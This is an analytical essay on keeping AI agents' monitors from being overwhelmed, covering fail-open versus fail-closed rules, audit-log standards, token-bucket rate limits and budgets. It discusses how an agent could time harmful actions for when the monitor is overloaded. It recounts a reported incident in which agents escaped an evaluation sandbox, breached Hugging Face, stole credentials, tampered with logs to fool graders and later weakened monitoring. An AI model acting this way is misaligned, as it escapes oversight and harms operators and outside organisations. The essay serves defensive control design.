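There appear to be no public incident reports of an AI agent waiting until its monitor was busy to take a harmful step. This is weak reassurance, because an operator would have to record the monitor's load alongside each action and find enough harmful actions to compare in order to detect such a pattern.

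People seem to time attacks for when oversight is thin. Most of the data on this comes from ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files so that attackers can demand payment. The security company Sophos (2026) analysed 661 incidents from 70 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers deployed 88% of ransomware payloads and carried out 79% of data theft outside business hours. The 88% is based on fewer than 661 incidents, because some of them were other kinds of attack.

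These percentages should be compared with the share of the week that falls outside working hours. For a 40-hour working week that share is 76% (128 of 168 hours), so an attacker who ignored the clock would launch about 76% of attacks then. The security company FireEye found the same figure in dozens of ransomware cases from 2017 to 2019. Security Affairs' *Most ransomware attacks take place outside the working hours* splits it into 49% on weekday nights and 27% at weekends, almost the same as those periods' shares of the week (48% and 29%). The article nevertheless concludes that the timing was no accident. FireEye was more careful, and said that some attackers "possibly intentionally" chose those times, as quoted in ITPro's *Ransomware attacks most likely to strike after-hours*.

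By the same baseline, Sophos's 79% for data theft is close to chance, while its 88% for ransomware is moderately above it. A survey by the security company Semperis of 1,500 IT and security professionals in ten countries gives clearer evidence of deliberate timing. According to SecurityBrief Asia, 52% of the reported ransomware incidents fell on weekends or holidays, which make up roughly 30% of the year. At those times, 78% of the organisations cut their security staffing by at least half. However, the survey relies on respondents' own reports, and companies that sell security services have an interest in the result.

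Ransomware groups also have time to choose when to deploy the ransomware. FireEye found that at least three days passed between the first malicious activity and deployment in 75% of cases. Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026) links the timing in the Sophos data to reduced staffing, which makes it less likely that anyone will interrupt the encryption.

The comparison with AI agents is loose. Criminals know when offices close, but an agent may know little about its monitor's schedule. The ransomware data also concern a shortage of people at night rather than of computing capacity at midday, so they give more reason to worry about unanswered alerts at weekends than about a slow AI monitor on a weekday morning.

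### Defences and what they cost

An operator can reserve hardware for the monitor so that other work doesn't slow it down, and can use the formula to work out how much. With one monitor and a 2-second review, utilisation can be at most 80% to keep the mean at 10 seconds, and at most 50% to keep it at 4 seconds. If review needs 10 GPUs on average and 20 at the peak, the operator needs 25 to stay at 80% during the peak, which is 15 more than the average load requires. At the $4.08 an hour that The Decoder reports for one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in April 2026, those 15 cost about $536,000 a year. That price had risen 48% in two months.

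Other jobs can use the idle GPUs if the monitor can take them back immediately. But reserved hardware protects the monitor only from competing jobs, so the delays return if the agents themselves produce more work for the monitor than the planned peak. Human reviewing time can also be reserved, though keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes at least 4.2 full-time employees (168 hours a week divided by 40), before accounting for holidays and illness.

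For asynchronous review, the operator can easily conceal the load by keeping the monitor's timing out of the agent's view. For synchronous review, the operator could release every verdict after the same fixed interval. The interval has to be long enough for nearly all verdicts at peak load, so it also delays verdicts at quiet times. A single monitor at 90% utilisation would need an interval of 92 seconds to cover 99% of its verdicts. A task with 100 reviewed steps would then spend more than two and a half hours waiting, compared with about seven minutes at 50% utilisation without the fixed interval. If ten monitors shared a queue, the interval would only need to be about 13 seconds, and the task would wait about 22 minutes.

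The operator can also give the same error message for an exhausted quota and an overloaded system. Honest users and agents then lose information that would help them wait or reschedule, and their retries may increase the load. Publishing peak hours creates a similar conflict, since a provider that wants customers to move work to quiet periods has to tell them when those periods are.

Holding irreversible actions until the monitor has reviewed them works even if the agent knows exactly how busy the monitor is. Pramod and colleagues give the example of stolen data, which nobody can recall once it has left. If 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions are irreversible, holding those 20 for an average of 20 seconds each adds less than seven minutes, while holding all 1,000 would add five and a half hours. At 99% utilisation, the 20 holds would add over an hour, so the delay is longest when the system is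 already slow. The operator also has to identify irreversible actions correctly in advance. A command that looks harmless may run a script that sends data out, and the system would not hold it.

Finally, the operator can later review whatever the monitor skipped or checked only briefly during peak periods. At DeepSeek's prices, doing this in off-peak hours would halve the token bill, though rereading material the monitor has already covered is still an extra cost. Later review can't prevent harm that has already happened, but it can limit the consequences and stop the agent from repeating it. If the operator reviews some quiet periods equally closely, it can also compare them with busy periods, which is necessary to test whether the agent timed its harmful steps deliberately.

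Transcripts can be reviewed later only if they have been kept. Sophos reports that cases with logs missing because of retention limits doubled in a year, largely because some firewalls kept logs for only seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours. If an operator reviews each week's peaks at the weekend, a 24-hour limit would delete most of the transcripts before the review, and a seven-day limit would leave only a day or two to investigate anything found in Monday's. Keeping full transcripts for longer means paying to store them and to protect any sensitive data in them.

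## What happens to actions the monitor has not reached

The argument's third premise is that actions the monitor does not review in time proceed anyway. This is true only if the operator allows it. An operator who holds irreversible actions at peak load makes the premise false for those actions. Operators could also hold every action, hold none, or follow one of several rules in between. The choice hardly matters until the agent produces more than the monitor can read, and then it matters a great deal.

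### One overloaded session

Under a fail-open rule, the agent carries on, and the monitor reads what it missed later or skips it for good. Under a fail-closed rule, the agent has to wait, so if the monitor stops, the agent stops too. The intermediate rules give up some protection to save time:

- The operator slows the agent to the monitor's pace. The agent may run ahead by a fixed number of actions and then has to wait.
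- Reversible actions proceed, and irreversible ones wait for a verdict.
- A cheaper monitor reads whatever the main monitor cannot reach.

Suppose an agent takes 600 actions, one every 6 seconds, and finishes in an hour if nothing delays it. The monitor takes 10 seconds to review each action, so it can review 6 a minute while the agent produces 10. Every twentieth action is irreversible. One of these, action 400, sends customer records to an outside address, and the monitor will detect the harm when it reviews that action.

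| Rule | Length of session | Verdict on action 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open, late review | 60 minutes | 27 minutes after the records leave |
| Fail-open, excess skipped | 60 minutes | Never, with a probability of 40% |
| Fail-closed | 160 minutes | Before the records leave |
| Agent at most 20 actions ahead | 97 minutes | 3 minutes after they leave |
| Irreversible actions wait but jump the queue | 68 minutes | Before they leave, with about 130 earlier actions unread |
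| Irreversible actions wait their turn | 103 minutes | Before they leave, with all earlier actions read |
| Cheaper monitor reads the excess | 60 minutes | Seconds after they leave |

Under late review, the records leave at minute 40 and the verdict arrives just before minute 67, after the session has ended. Skipping the actions it has no capacity to review avoids a backlog, but the monitor then never reads 240 of the 600 actions.

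The fail-closed session takes 160 minutes, although the reviews alone need only 100, because the monitor is idle while the agent prepares its next action and the agent is idle during the review. Letting the agent run 20 actions ahead removes most of this idle time. It also limits the delay before a verdict to 200 seconds (20 reviews of 10 seconds), however long the session lasts. The records still leave, but the agent takes only about 20 more actions before the verdict arrives, compared with 200 under late review.

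If only the irreversible actions wait, the operator must also decide when the monitor reads them. A held action that moves to the front of the queue waits about 15 seconds, but the monitor then judges action 400 without having read about 130 of the actions before it, and monitors catch fewer attacks when they lack context. If the held action keeps its place in the queue, the monitor reads everything before it first. The session still takes much less than 160 minutes, because the monitor reads the reversible actions while the agent works. Holding only the irreversible actions and reading them in order is probably the best of the rules for a session like this one.

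Both versions depend on the operator classifying actions correctly, and a reversible action may still be hard to undo. Suppose the agent wrongly changes a configuration file at action 350. Restoring the file is easy, but in the queue-jumping version the agent will have taken well over a hundred more steps before the monitor reads that action, and some of them may depend on the change.

The value of a second monitor that uses less compute depends on how much it misses. Suppose the main monitor reads 60% of actions and catches 90% of the harmful ones, while the second reads the remaining 40% and catches 60% of the harmful ones. If harmful actions are as likely as any others to fall in the remainder, the two monitors together catch 78% of them, compared with 54% if nothing reads the remainder. If the agent can arrange for a harmful action to fall in the remainder, the chance of catching it is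 60% with the second monitor and zero without it. In this session neither monitor can block an action, because the agent does not wait for either.

### What auditing standards do when the log is full

Designers of audit logs faced the same question long before AI agents existed. An audit log records events such as logins and permission changes so that someone can later find out who did what. When the log is full, the system can either continue without recording events or stop.

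The standard American treatment is in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). Control AU-4 requires organisations to allocate enough storage for the logs they have decided to keep. Control AU-5 covers logging failures, including running out of storage. The organisation must alert named people within a set time and then take any further actions it has chosen, such as "overwriting oldest audit records", "shutting down the system" or "stopping the generation of audit records". It may also choose to do nothing after the alert, so the basic control permits a fail-open rule.

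Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, covers the same case in a requirement called FAU_STG.5. A developer who claims to meet it must choose one of three responses to a full log and may add others. These options and NIST's optional enhancements to AU-5 correspond closely to the rules for an overloaded monitor:

| Provision | Options, as worded | Equivalent for an agent's monitor |
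|---|---|---|
| AU-5(3) | "reject" or "delay" traffic above a threshold | Refuse new work or slow the agent |
| AU-5(4) | "full system shutdown" | Stop every agent |
| AU-5(4) | "partial system shutdown" | Stop some agents or tools |
| AU-5(4) | "degraded operational mode with limited mission or business functionality available" | Allow only reversible actions |
| AU-5(5) | "alternate audit logging capability" | Use a cheaper monitor |
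| FAU_STG.5 | "ignore audited events" | Let actions proceed unread |
| FAU_STG.5 | "prevent audited events, except those taken by the authorized user with special rights" | Hold actions, except those of human responders |
| FAU_STG.5 | "overwrite the oldest stored audit records" | Drop the oldest unread actions |

The exception for an authorised user is needed so that someone can act while the log is full, if only to empty it. In a system of monitored agents, the exception should go to the people who respond to the overload. If an agent had it, its actions would go ahead without being read while the monitor was overloaded.

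AU-5(3) ties the traffic limit to the log's capacity, and organisations can adjust the limit when that capacity changes. AU-5(5) allows a substitute that does only part of the main system's work, because it may be needed only briefly. An operator could likewise use a monitor that uses less compute as a stopgap, with a time limit, since without one it might become the permanent monitor for busy hours.

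Both standards also provide for action before the log is full. AU-5(1) requires a warning when storage reaches a chosen percentage of its maximum, and FAU_STG.4 requires the product to respond when stored data passes a set limit. A comparable monitor would send an alert about its backlog early enough for someone to act before the overload rule takes effect.

NIST groups its controls into baselines for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. CSF Tools' *AU-5*, an online copy of the control, lists the base control in all three. The storage warning and real-time alerts appear only in the high baseline. The enhancements that reject traffic, shut the system down or supply a substitute log appear in none, so the baselines don't require an organisation to stop any activity when logging fails.

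American defence rules are stricter but allow exceptions. One of several reproduced in ATO Pathways' *Shutdown System When Auditing Failures Occur* requires Microsoft's SQL Server database to shut down when auditing fails, including when there is no space for more records. Where availability matters most, however, the database must keep running, preferably by overwriting the oldest records first.

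STIG Viewer's *Trend Micro TippingPoint IDPS Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2024) treats shutdown as a last resort for a device that detects and blocks network attacks, because shutting it down would also end the protection. Administrators must instead give the device ample storage, including at least 30 million rows for its event log. The same reasoning would apply to an AI agent that defends a network, but not to most coding agents.

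The comparison between logs and monitors has limits. A full log loses information, whether it ignores new events or overwrites old ones. When a monitor is overloaded, someone can still read the transcript later if the operator keeps it, so a fail-open rule does less damage to a later investigation. But operators usually want a monitor to prevent harm, not just support an investigation as a log does, and reading the transcript late may be useless for prevention.

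### The case for holding unread actions

The argument for a fail-closed rule has four premises:

1. An operator cannot tell which unread actions are harmful.
2. Some harm cannot be undone after the action takes effect.
3. If unread actions proceed during an overload, an agent that can cause or wait for one can get a harmful action through.
4. Holding an action usually costs only time.
5. Therefore, the operator should hold unread actions when the monitor cannot keep up.

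Premise 1 is true almost by definition, but it does not say how many unread actions are harmful. An operator could accept a tiny risk to avoid a large delay. Let *q* be the probability that an unread action causes harm that a review would have prevented, *H* the cost of that harm and *d* the cost of the delay. Holding the action is worthwhile when:

*q* × *H* > *d*

If a delay costs 5 cents and one unread action in 100,000 causes preventable harm, holding each action until the monitor reads it is worthwhile when the harm costs more than $5,000 on average. An agent's request to list the files in a test folder would not be worth holding, but a transfer of customer records probably would.

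Premise 3 makes *q* hard to estimate. The operator can measure how often harmful actions occur in ordinary traffic, but under a fail-open rule an uncooperative agent would concentrate them among the actions the monitor has not read. If this makes *q* ten times as high, the threshold in the example falls from $5,000 to $500. An estimate from quiet periods will therefore make fail-open look safer than it is, unless the agent does not tend to exploit overloads. No public incident report describes an agent doing so, so operators can only guess how much to correct the estimate.

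Premise 2 supports holding irreversible actions but gives little support for holding the rest. If the operator can easily undo an action, *H* includes only the damage done before the verdict and the resources needed for the repair. The argument therefore justifies holding only the actions with a large *H*, which is close to the rule that irreversible actions wait until the monitor has reviewed them.

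### What a stoppage costs

Most of the disagreement concerns premise 4. If an overload stops the work, anyone who can overload the monitor can stop the work. An agent could do this by accident, and an outsider could do it on purpose, for example by getting the agent to read a very large amount of text.

False alarms can stop work even when the monitor has spare capacity. Some of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested flagged most transcripts in which the agent had refused a harmful request. If each flag had stopped the session, an outsider could have halted an agent by making a harmful request that it refused. The test measured only flags, so it shows only that the opportunity exists. OpenAI has also had to tune its monitor for long sessions to interrupt less often, though no attacker was involved.

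Someone who overloads the monitor can halt the work if actions must wait for review, but under a fail-open rule, which lets unread actions proceed, they can get actions past the monitor. Most operators would prefer the halt, which is also easier to notice. NIST points out in a related control, AU-6(5), that comparing audit records with performance data can uncover denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable by overloading it. Giving each agent its own share of the monitor's capacity would also confine the halt to the agent that caused it. But if the work is urgent, such as keeping a hospital's systems running, the halt may be the worse outcome.

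Stoppages also give operators a reason to loosen the rule. A monitor that is overloaded 1% of the time would stop its agents for about seven hours a month, mostly when people are busiest. Someone will be tempted to switch the rule off until the backlog clears, and may forget to switch it back on. Many users of coding agents have turned off approval prompts to avoid much shorter delays. The standards allow for similar pressure to keep systems running, since NIST leaves shutdown out of its baselines and the defence rules exempt systems for which availability matters most.

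This is probably the most serious objection in practice, because if it is right, a fail-closed rule will become a fail-open one at the busiest times. The operator can reduce the pressure to suspend the rule by holding fewer actions. In the session above, a rule that covers only the irreversible actions holds 30 of the 600. If that rule is always on, it may well prevent more harm than one that covers all 600 but is off whenever the monitor is overloaded. The operator can also decide in advance who may suspend the rule, for which kinds of action and for how long, so that nobody has to decide during an outage.

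Finally, stopping an agent midway can also do damage. Suppose an agent is moving a database to a new server. If it stops after redirecting users to the new server but before copying all the records, users will find some of their data missing. Letting the agent continue might be safer than stopping it there, even if the monitor doesn't read its next few steps.

The operator can avoid many such cases by choosing where the agent stops. The monitor could review the whole move before the first step and, if it approves, let the move finish before the next hold. This works best if the move is a fixed script, since an agent that decides each step as it goes can depart from what the monitor approved. The operator also has to decide which sequences qualify, because an agent that could declare its own work uninterruptible could exempt itself from the rule.

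### The alerts before and after the Hugging Face breach

An operator can also let an agent continue after an alert has reached a person, as happened in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. They could reach only a few things from their isolated environment, including Artifactory, OpenAI's internal software-package service.

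According to OpenAI's technical report, agents obtained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June. The next day a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a scan for network services that might let someone in. Responders traced the scan to the evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff still advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

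The activity continued until it made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. While investigating the outage, responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had gained administrator-level control. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The overload had cut the agents off from the service and led staff to look more closely, neither of which the alert of 27 June had done.

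Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July after a short interruption. Early on 8 July, agents again reached the internet through Artifactory, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

Stopping work offers little protection if the people who restart it don't know why it should have stopped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders responsible for the July response to the outage did not know how significant the communication between agents was.

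OpenAI was also slow to stop the agents after the next alert. On 19 July its security tool flagged unusual activity at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents stole credentials at 14:43, used them to read 956 stored secrets, and gained full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud. Pausing the runs within half an hour of the alert would have stopped them more than two hours before the theft, but staff linked the alert to ExploitGym only later, so they might not have known in time which runs to pause. OpenAI has since been building tools that can halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task.

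The failure occurred because the evaluations had no misalignment monitors running and the people who received the June alert let the work continue, not because agents exhausted a monitor's compute. The agents tried to deceive the software that graded their tasks, including by tampering with their own message logs. But OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use changed what graders or monitors ultimately received. It also reported "little evidence" of attempts to thwart human reviewers. OpenAI was assessing its own models, though it based these findings on a review of millions of runs.

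In August, OpenAI set a stricter rule for training and evaluations. A likely violation of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as an immediate pause of the training run or evaluation.

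This rule requires responders to have a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they apparently let it continue unless they had a reason to stop it. The port sweep of 27 June was real, so staff who applied the rule strictly would have had to pause the run. But an evaluation of hacking skills involves a lot of activity that looks like an attack, so a responder could still dismiss such an alert as false because the activity seems to be part of the task.

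The rule also leaves pausing to people. Diario TI reported that an automatic pause was still in preparation in late October. OpenAI said in August that it was working on a way to terminate evaluations after a short period if nobody answers.

A further 30-minute target applies to issuing the alert, but sources differ on when that period begins. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) counts from when the activity reaches the monitoring system, which would include any time spent in a backlog. OpenAI counts from when the system surfaces the activity, which excludes the backlog. On OpenAI's count, the pause could come an hour after the monitor recognises the harm. In the overloaded session with late review, it could come 87 minutes after the customer records left and more than an hour after the agent finished.

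OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents often described what they were doing in their chain of thought. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident closely and improving its monitors' ability to recognise this behaviour in the process. An earlier page would also have helped only if the responders had stopped the run, which they did not do on 27 June.

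Automatic termination would remove the dependence on a responder's judgement when nobody answers, but it would make false alarms more harmful, because a terminated evaluation may lose its work while a paused one can resume where it stopped. If one critical alert a week were false and staff failed to answer a tenth of these in time, the rule would wrongly end about five evaluations a year. That loss seems small compared with a breach like the one in July, as long as false alarms stay that rare. With ten false alarms a day, the same rate of missed alerts would end one evaluation a day.

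## Budgets and rate limits that keep review ahead of the agent

The second premise, that the agent determines how much there is to review, holds only if nobody sets a maximum. An operator can set one in advance by limiting how much review work an agent may cause and providing enough monitor capacity to handle it. Network engineers worked out the mathematics for this in the 1980s and 1990s. It gives the longest possible wait for a verdict, whereas the usual queueing formulas give the average wait.

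### The token bucket

A token bucket is a rate limit with two settings, a sustained rate *r* and a burst allowance *b*. The bucket holds up to *b* permits and refills at *r* permits a second. Each unit of work uses one permit, and work has to wait when there are too few permits. The "tokens" in the name are these permits, not language model tokens, though here one permit covers one monitor token.

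In any period of *t* seconds, an agent can cause at most *b* + *rt* tokens of review work, because a full bucket holds *b* tokens and refills at *r* tokens per second. After a quiet period, an agent can use all *b* tokens at once, but its long-run average cannot exceed *r* tokens per second.

Le Boudec and Thiran, in *Network Calculus*, describe the same rule in reverse, as a leaky bucket that fills as data arrive and drains at rate *r*. Data exceed the limit if they would make the bucket overflow, and a network may discard them, give them low priority or hold them until they fit. An agent's operator would normally hold the excess actions, as under a fail-closed rule.

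### The longest possible wait

*A Calculus for Network Delay* (Cruz, 1987) showed that limits of this kind on the traffic entering a network are enough to calculate upper bounds on delay and storage. The theory uses no probabilities and, unlike the formula for mean delay, assumes only that the traffic stays within its limits, so the bounds hold even if an agent acts at the worst possible moments.

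The monitor must also guarantee a minimum speed. Suppose that whenever work is waiting, the monitor starts within *T* seconds and then reads at least *R* tokens a second. In *u* seconds of continuous backlog, it therefore reads at least *R*(*u* − *T*) tokens once *u* exceeds *T*. The start-up delay *T* might be the time needed to load the monitor model or finish another job. If *R* is at least *r*, and the monitor reads work in the order it arrives:

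- longest wait = *T* + *b*/*R*
- largest backlog = *b* + *rT*

Le Boudec and Thiran derive both from more general theorems, but this case has a short proof. Take any moment when work is waiting, and let *u* be the number of seconds since the queue was last empty. For the backlog:

1. At most *b* + *ru* tokens have arrived in those *u* seconds.
2. If *u* is no more than *T*, the monitor may have read nothing yet. The backlog is then at most *b* + *ru*, which is no more than *b* + *rT*.
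3. If *u* is more than *T*, the monitor has read at least *R*(*u* − *T*) tokens. The backlog is then at most *b* + *ru* − *R*(*u* − *T*), which equals *b* + *rT* − (*R* − *r*)(*u* − *T*). Because *R* is at least *r*, this is again no more than *b* + *rT*.

For the wait, consider a token that arrives at that moment:

1. Including this token, at most *b* + *ru* tokens have arrived since the queue was last empty.
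2. The monitor finishes reading them within *T* + (*b* + *ru*)/*R* seconds of that time, and *u* of those seconds have already passed.
3. The token therefore waits at most *T* + *b*/*R* − *u*(1 − *r*/*R*) seconds, which is never more than *T* + *b*/*R*.

Neither bound can be improved. Le Boudec and Thiran show that a source reaches both if it uses its whole burst allowance at once and then continues at the full rate. If *r* is greater than *R*, the backlog can grow indefinitely.

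### An example in monitor tokens

Suppose an operator sets *b* at 600,000 monitor tokens and *r* at 20,000 a second. The monitor guarantees 30,000 a second after a start-up delay of 5 seconds. The longest wait is 5 + 600,000/30,000 = 25 seconds, and the largest backlog is 600,000 + 20,000 × 5 = 700,000 tokens. If the agent uses its whole allowance as early as possible, the queue develops like this:

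| Seconds since the burst | Tokens submitted | Tokens read | Backlog | Wait for the newest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600,000 | 0 | 600,000 | 25 seconds |
| 5 | 700,000 | 0 | 700,000 | 23 seconds |
| 30 | 1,200,000 | 750,000 | 450,000 | 15 seconds |
| 75 | 2,100,000 | 2,100,000 | 0 | 0 seconds |

The backlog clears after 75 seconds even though the agent never slows below its sustained rate. If the monitor read only 20,000 tokens a second, the bounds would still exist, but the backlog would stay at 700,000 tokens and every later token would wait 35 seconds.

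An operator can also choose these settings by starting from the longest acceptable wait. To guarantee a verdict within 10 seconds, the operator could cut the burst allowance to 150,000 tokens or raise the monitor's speed to 120,000 tokens a second. The first option delays more of the agent's work, and the second requires four times the monitor capacity. Guaranteeing a verdict in less than 5 seconds would also require a shorter start-up delay.

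All of this depends on *R* being a guaranteed minimum. A rented monitor that averages 30,000 tokens a second but sometimes drops to 10,000 does not qualify. If a third of the monitor's hardware fails, *R* falls to 20,000 and the longest wait rises to 35 seconds. If half of it fails, *R* is below *r* and the wait has no upper limit, so the operator must lower the agents' limits when the monitor loses capacity. The operator can test the guarantee by sending an idle monitor 600,000 tokens at once, followed by 20,000 a second, and timing the verdicts.

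### What the limit should count

A limit on the number of actions does not limit the amount of review work. If an agent takes 60 actions a minute and each takes 500 tokens to review, the monitor has to read 30,000 tokens a minute. If each action takes 20,000 tokens to review, the monitor has to read 1.2 million tokens a minute, forty times as much, even though the agent is still within its limit.

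Governments have had the same problem with requests that people write using AI. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases in which officials or reputable third parties linked a surge in demand to AI. They point out that rate limits are unlikely to help when requests become more complex rather than more numerous. In 34 of the cases, requests had become more complex without any recorded increase in number. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

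The limit should therefore be in monitor tokens, including those the monitor writes. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026), an experiment on how language models use a fixed budget, has a method for enforcing such a limit. Before each call, the software counts the input tokens exactly, reserves the maximum possible output and refuses the call if the total exceeds the remaining budget. Because output costs more than input, the software counts each input token as 0.17 output tokens, the ratio of the model's prices ($0.75 and $4.50 per million). On this scale, a review that reads 12,000 tokens and may write 1,000 uses about 3,000 units. The operator can return any unused reserve to the budget.

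Tool results complicate this because their length is unknown until the tool has run. The software that runs the agent can check a result's length before passing it on. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, put their limits at this point to stop a malicious tool from running up the agent's bill with inflated results. Their moderate setting allows 20,000 tokens per turn and 50,000 per session. The software could also hold a long result until the monitor's allowance covers reading it. A result larger than the whole burst allowance would never fit, so the software would have to split or refuse it.

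With a cumulative monitor, the operator also needs to cap the length of a session. Suppose an agent adds a 500-token message every 6 seconds, and the monitor rereads the whole transcript each time. After 240 messages, or 24 minutes, each verdict requires reading 120,000 tokens, which uses the full 20,000 tokens a second. The agent then has to slow down as its transcript grows. By message 1,200, one verdict needs the entire burst allowance of 600,000 tokens, so the agent can take a step only every 30 seconds. The next message makes the transcript too long to review.

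The rate limit still protects the monitor in this example, but it eventually stops the agent. If the operator caps the session at 100,000 tokens (200 messages), the monitor reads at most 100,000 tokens per verdict and demand never exceeds about 16,700 tokens a second, so the agent can work at full speed throughout. Past the cap, the agent can continue in a new session if the monitor receives notes from the old one, or the monitor can switch to reading the transcript in overlapping pieces.

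### Separate allowances

If ten agents share the monitor in the example, the operator can give each a burst allowance of 60,000 tokens and a rate of 2,000 tokens a second. Together they can cause no more review work than before, so no verdict takes longer than 25 seconds. But if one agent's limit fails, that agent can fill the queue and delay the other nine agents' reviews indefinitely.

The operator can prevent this by reserving part of the monitor's speed for each agent. With 3,000 tokens a second reserved, an agent waits at most 5 + 60,000/3,000 = 25 seconds, whatever the others do. Busy agents can use unused shares as long as the monitor can reclaim them immediately. Le Boudec and Thiran note that practical versions of generalised processor sharing, a fair-sharing scheme, all guarantee each stream of traffic a minimum rate after a start-up delay. The bounds require this kind of guarantee.

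Separate limits also matter when some reviews have priority. An operator may want the monitor to read irreversible actions first, but without a limit on these urgent reviews, an agent whose actions often count as irreversible could delay ordinary reviews for as long as it kept working. Le Boudec and Thiran show that low-priority work has a guaranteed rate if the high-priority work has its own token bucket. Suppose the monitor reads 30,000 tokens a second, and urgent reviews have a burst allowance of 100,000 tokens and a rate of 10,000 a second. Ordinary reviews are then guaranteed the remaining 20,000 a second after a delay of at most 100,000/20,000 = 5 seconds.

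The operator can limit escalations to human reviewers in the same way. Suppose the agents may escalate 12 cases at once and 4 an hour after that. Suppose also that a team on duty around the clock starts reviewing within half an hour and handles 6 cases an hour. No case then waits longer than two and a half hours, and the queue never exceeds 14 cases. This assumes the reviewers keep up their pace and handle cases of similar length.

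### A joint cap for each principal

A limit on each agent is easy to get around if agents can start other agents. An agent that delegates work to nine sub-agents, each with its own allowance, can cause ten times as much review work as the operator planned. The agent may not be trying to evade the limit, since delegating is often a sensible way to do a large task.

The operator can instead set a single cap for all the agents and sub-agents working for one principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf they act. A sub-agent then draws on its principal's allowance without adding to it. The operator can combine this cap with individual limits by requiring every action to fit within both. Le Boudec and Thiran likewise require traffic subject to several buckets to satisfy all of them.

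Some stock exchanges similarly charge traders who send very many orders for each trade they complete. The National Stock Exchange of India's *Levy of charges for High Order to Trade Ratio* (2013) calculates these charges daily for each member firm, so a firm can't reduce them by dividing its orders among several trading programs. The exchange counts changes to existing orders as well as new orders, according to one of its circulars, since each change is another message to process.

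A joint cap works only if the operator knows which agents belong to whom. Inside a company this is fairly easy, because agents usually run under an employee's account. It is harder for a public service if one customer can open many accounts. Schmitz and colleagues recommend strong digital identity checks partly because such checks let a government enforce limits per claimant automatically.

Companies already cap spending per person. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that Uber rolled out coding agents to roughly 5,000 engineers, used up its 2026 AI budget by April, and then capped spending on the agents at $1,500 per employee per month. If all 5,000 engineers reached the cap, they would spend $7.5 million a month. If monitoring used 20% of the agents' compute, as OpenAI estimated for its own systems, review would cost $1.5 million a month. The spending cap would limit review work only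 while that percentage stayed the same, so it is a useful addition to a limit in monitor tokens but a poor substitute for one.

### Who controls the monitor's budget

An operator who fixes the monitor's budget once a year will probably find it too small. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites a panel of transactions in which average monthly spending on AI tokens grew thirteenfold in eighteen months. If review work grew at the same rate, a fixed budget that covered all of it at the start would cover less than 8% of it at the end. Forecasts are not much help either, since 80% of enterprises in a survey of 372 missed their AI infrastructure forecasts by more than 25%.

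It is safer to tie the monitor's budget to the agents' budget, so that every additional $100 for agents automatically adds, say, $20 for review. The operator has to measure that ratio regularly and set it high enough for the most demanding workloads.

The agents and their monitor should have separate budgets. If a company in Uber's position had paid for both from the same budget, it would have had nothing left for review by April. It would then have had to choose between stopping the agents and running them unmonitored, and a team with a deadline would be tempted to keep them running.

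For the same reason, people whose pay or promotion depends on the agents' output should not set the limits. They see the delays a limit causes every day but rarely see its benefit. They may also raise the limit in small steps that each look harmless. Five increases of 10% raise a limit of 20,000 tokens a second to about 32,000, more than the example monitor can read. Someone responsible for the monitor should check each increase against the available capacity before approving it.

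The agent should have no access to the settings. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents weakened monitoring while carrying out ordinary tasks, so an operator cannot rely on an agent's good intentions to keep a limit in place. The limit should run outside the agent's environment, under credentials the agent does not have. If agents can ask the monitor for advice before they act, those requests should count against their allowance. Otherwise an agent could use up the monitor's capacity by asking questions.

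### Adding agents only when review can keep up

An operator can also use the bounds to check whether the monitor can support more agents. Suppose the current agents have a combined burst allowance of 600,000 tokens and a combined rate of 20,000 tokens a second, and a team wants to add agents with a burst allowance of 300,000 and a rate of 8,000. The new combined rate of 28,000 is below the monitor's 30,000, so the backlog would remain bounded, but the longest wait would rise from 25 to 35 seconds. If the operator had promised verdicts within 30 seconds, the new agents could have a burst allowance of only 150,000 until the monitor got faster.

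If the new agents needed 15,000 tokens a second instead, the combined rate would be 35,000 and the backlog could grow without limit. The operator would have to add at least 5,000 tokens a second of monitor capacity before adding those agents. An operator should repeat the calculation whenever a new model replaces an old one, because a faster model can produce more text with the same number of agents.

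This rule can delay a launch. Chips were scarce in 2026, and an operator who had just obtained more might have to assign some to review before starting any new agents. Starting the agents first and adding review later creates a predictable overload.

### Charging for volume

An operator could charge for review work instead of setting a firm limit, and let users decide how much review their tasks are worth. Takáts proposed a fee for similar reasons, to keep banks from reporting every transaction as suspicious. Stock exchanges have tested the idea. Automated traders can send many orders and cancel most of them, and the exchange has to process them all even though it typically earns money from completed trades.

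Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2014), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, studied an Oslo Stock Exchange fee that applied only to traders who sent more than 70 orders for each completed trade. Traders quickly changed their behaviour to avoid the fee, and their ratio of orders to trades fell. In the 2018 version, Jørgensen and colleagues report that the fee left market quality largely unaffected, as measured by the volume of orders available (depth), the gap between buying and selling prices (the spread) and price volatility.

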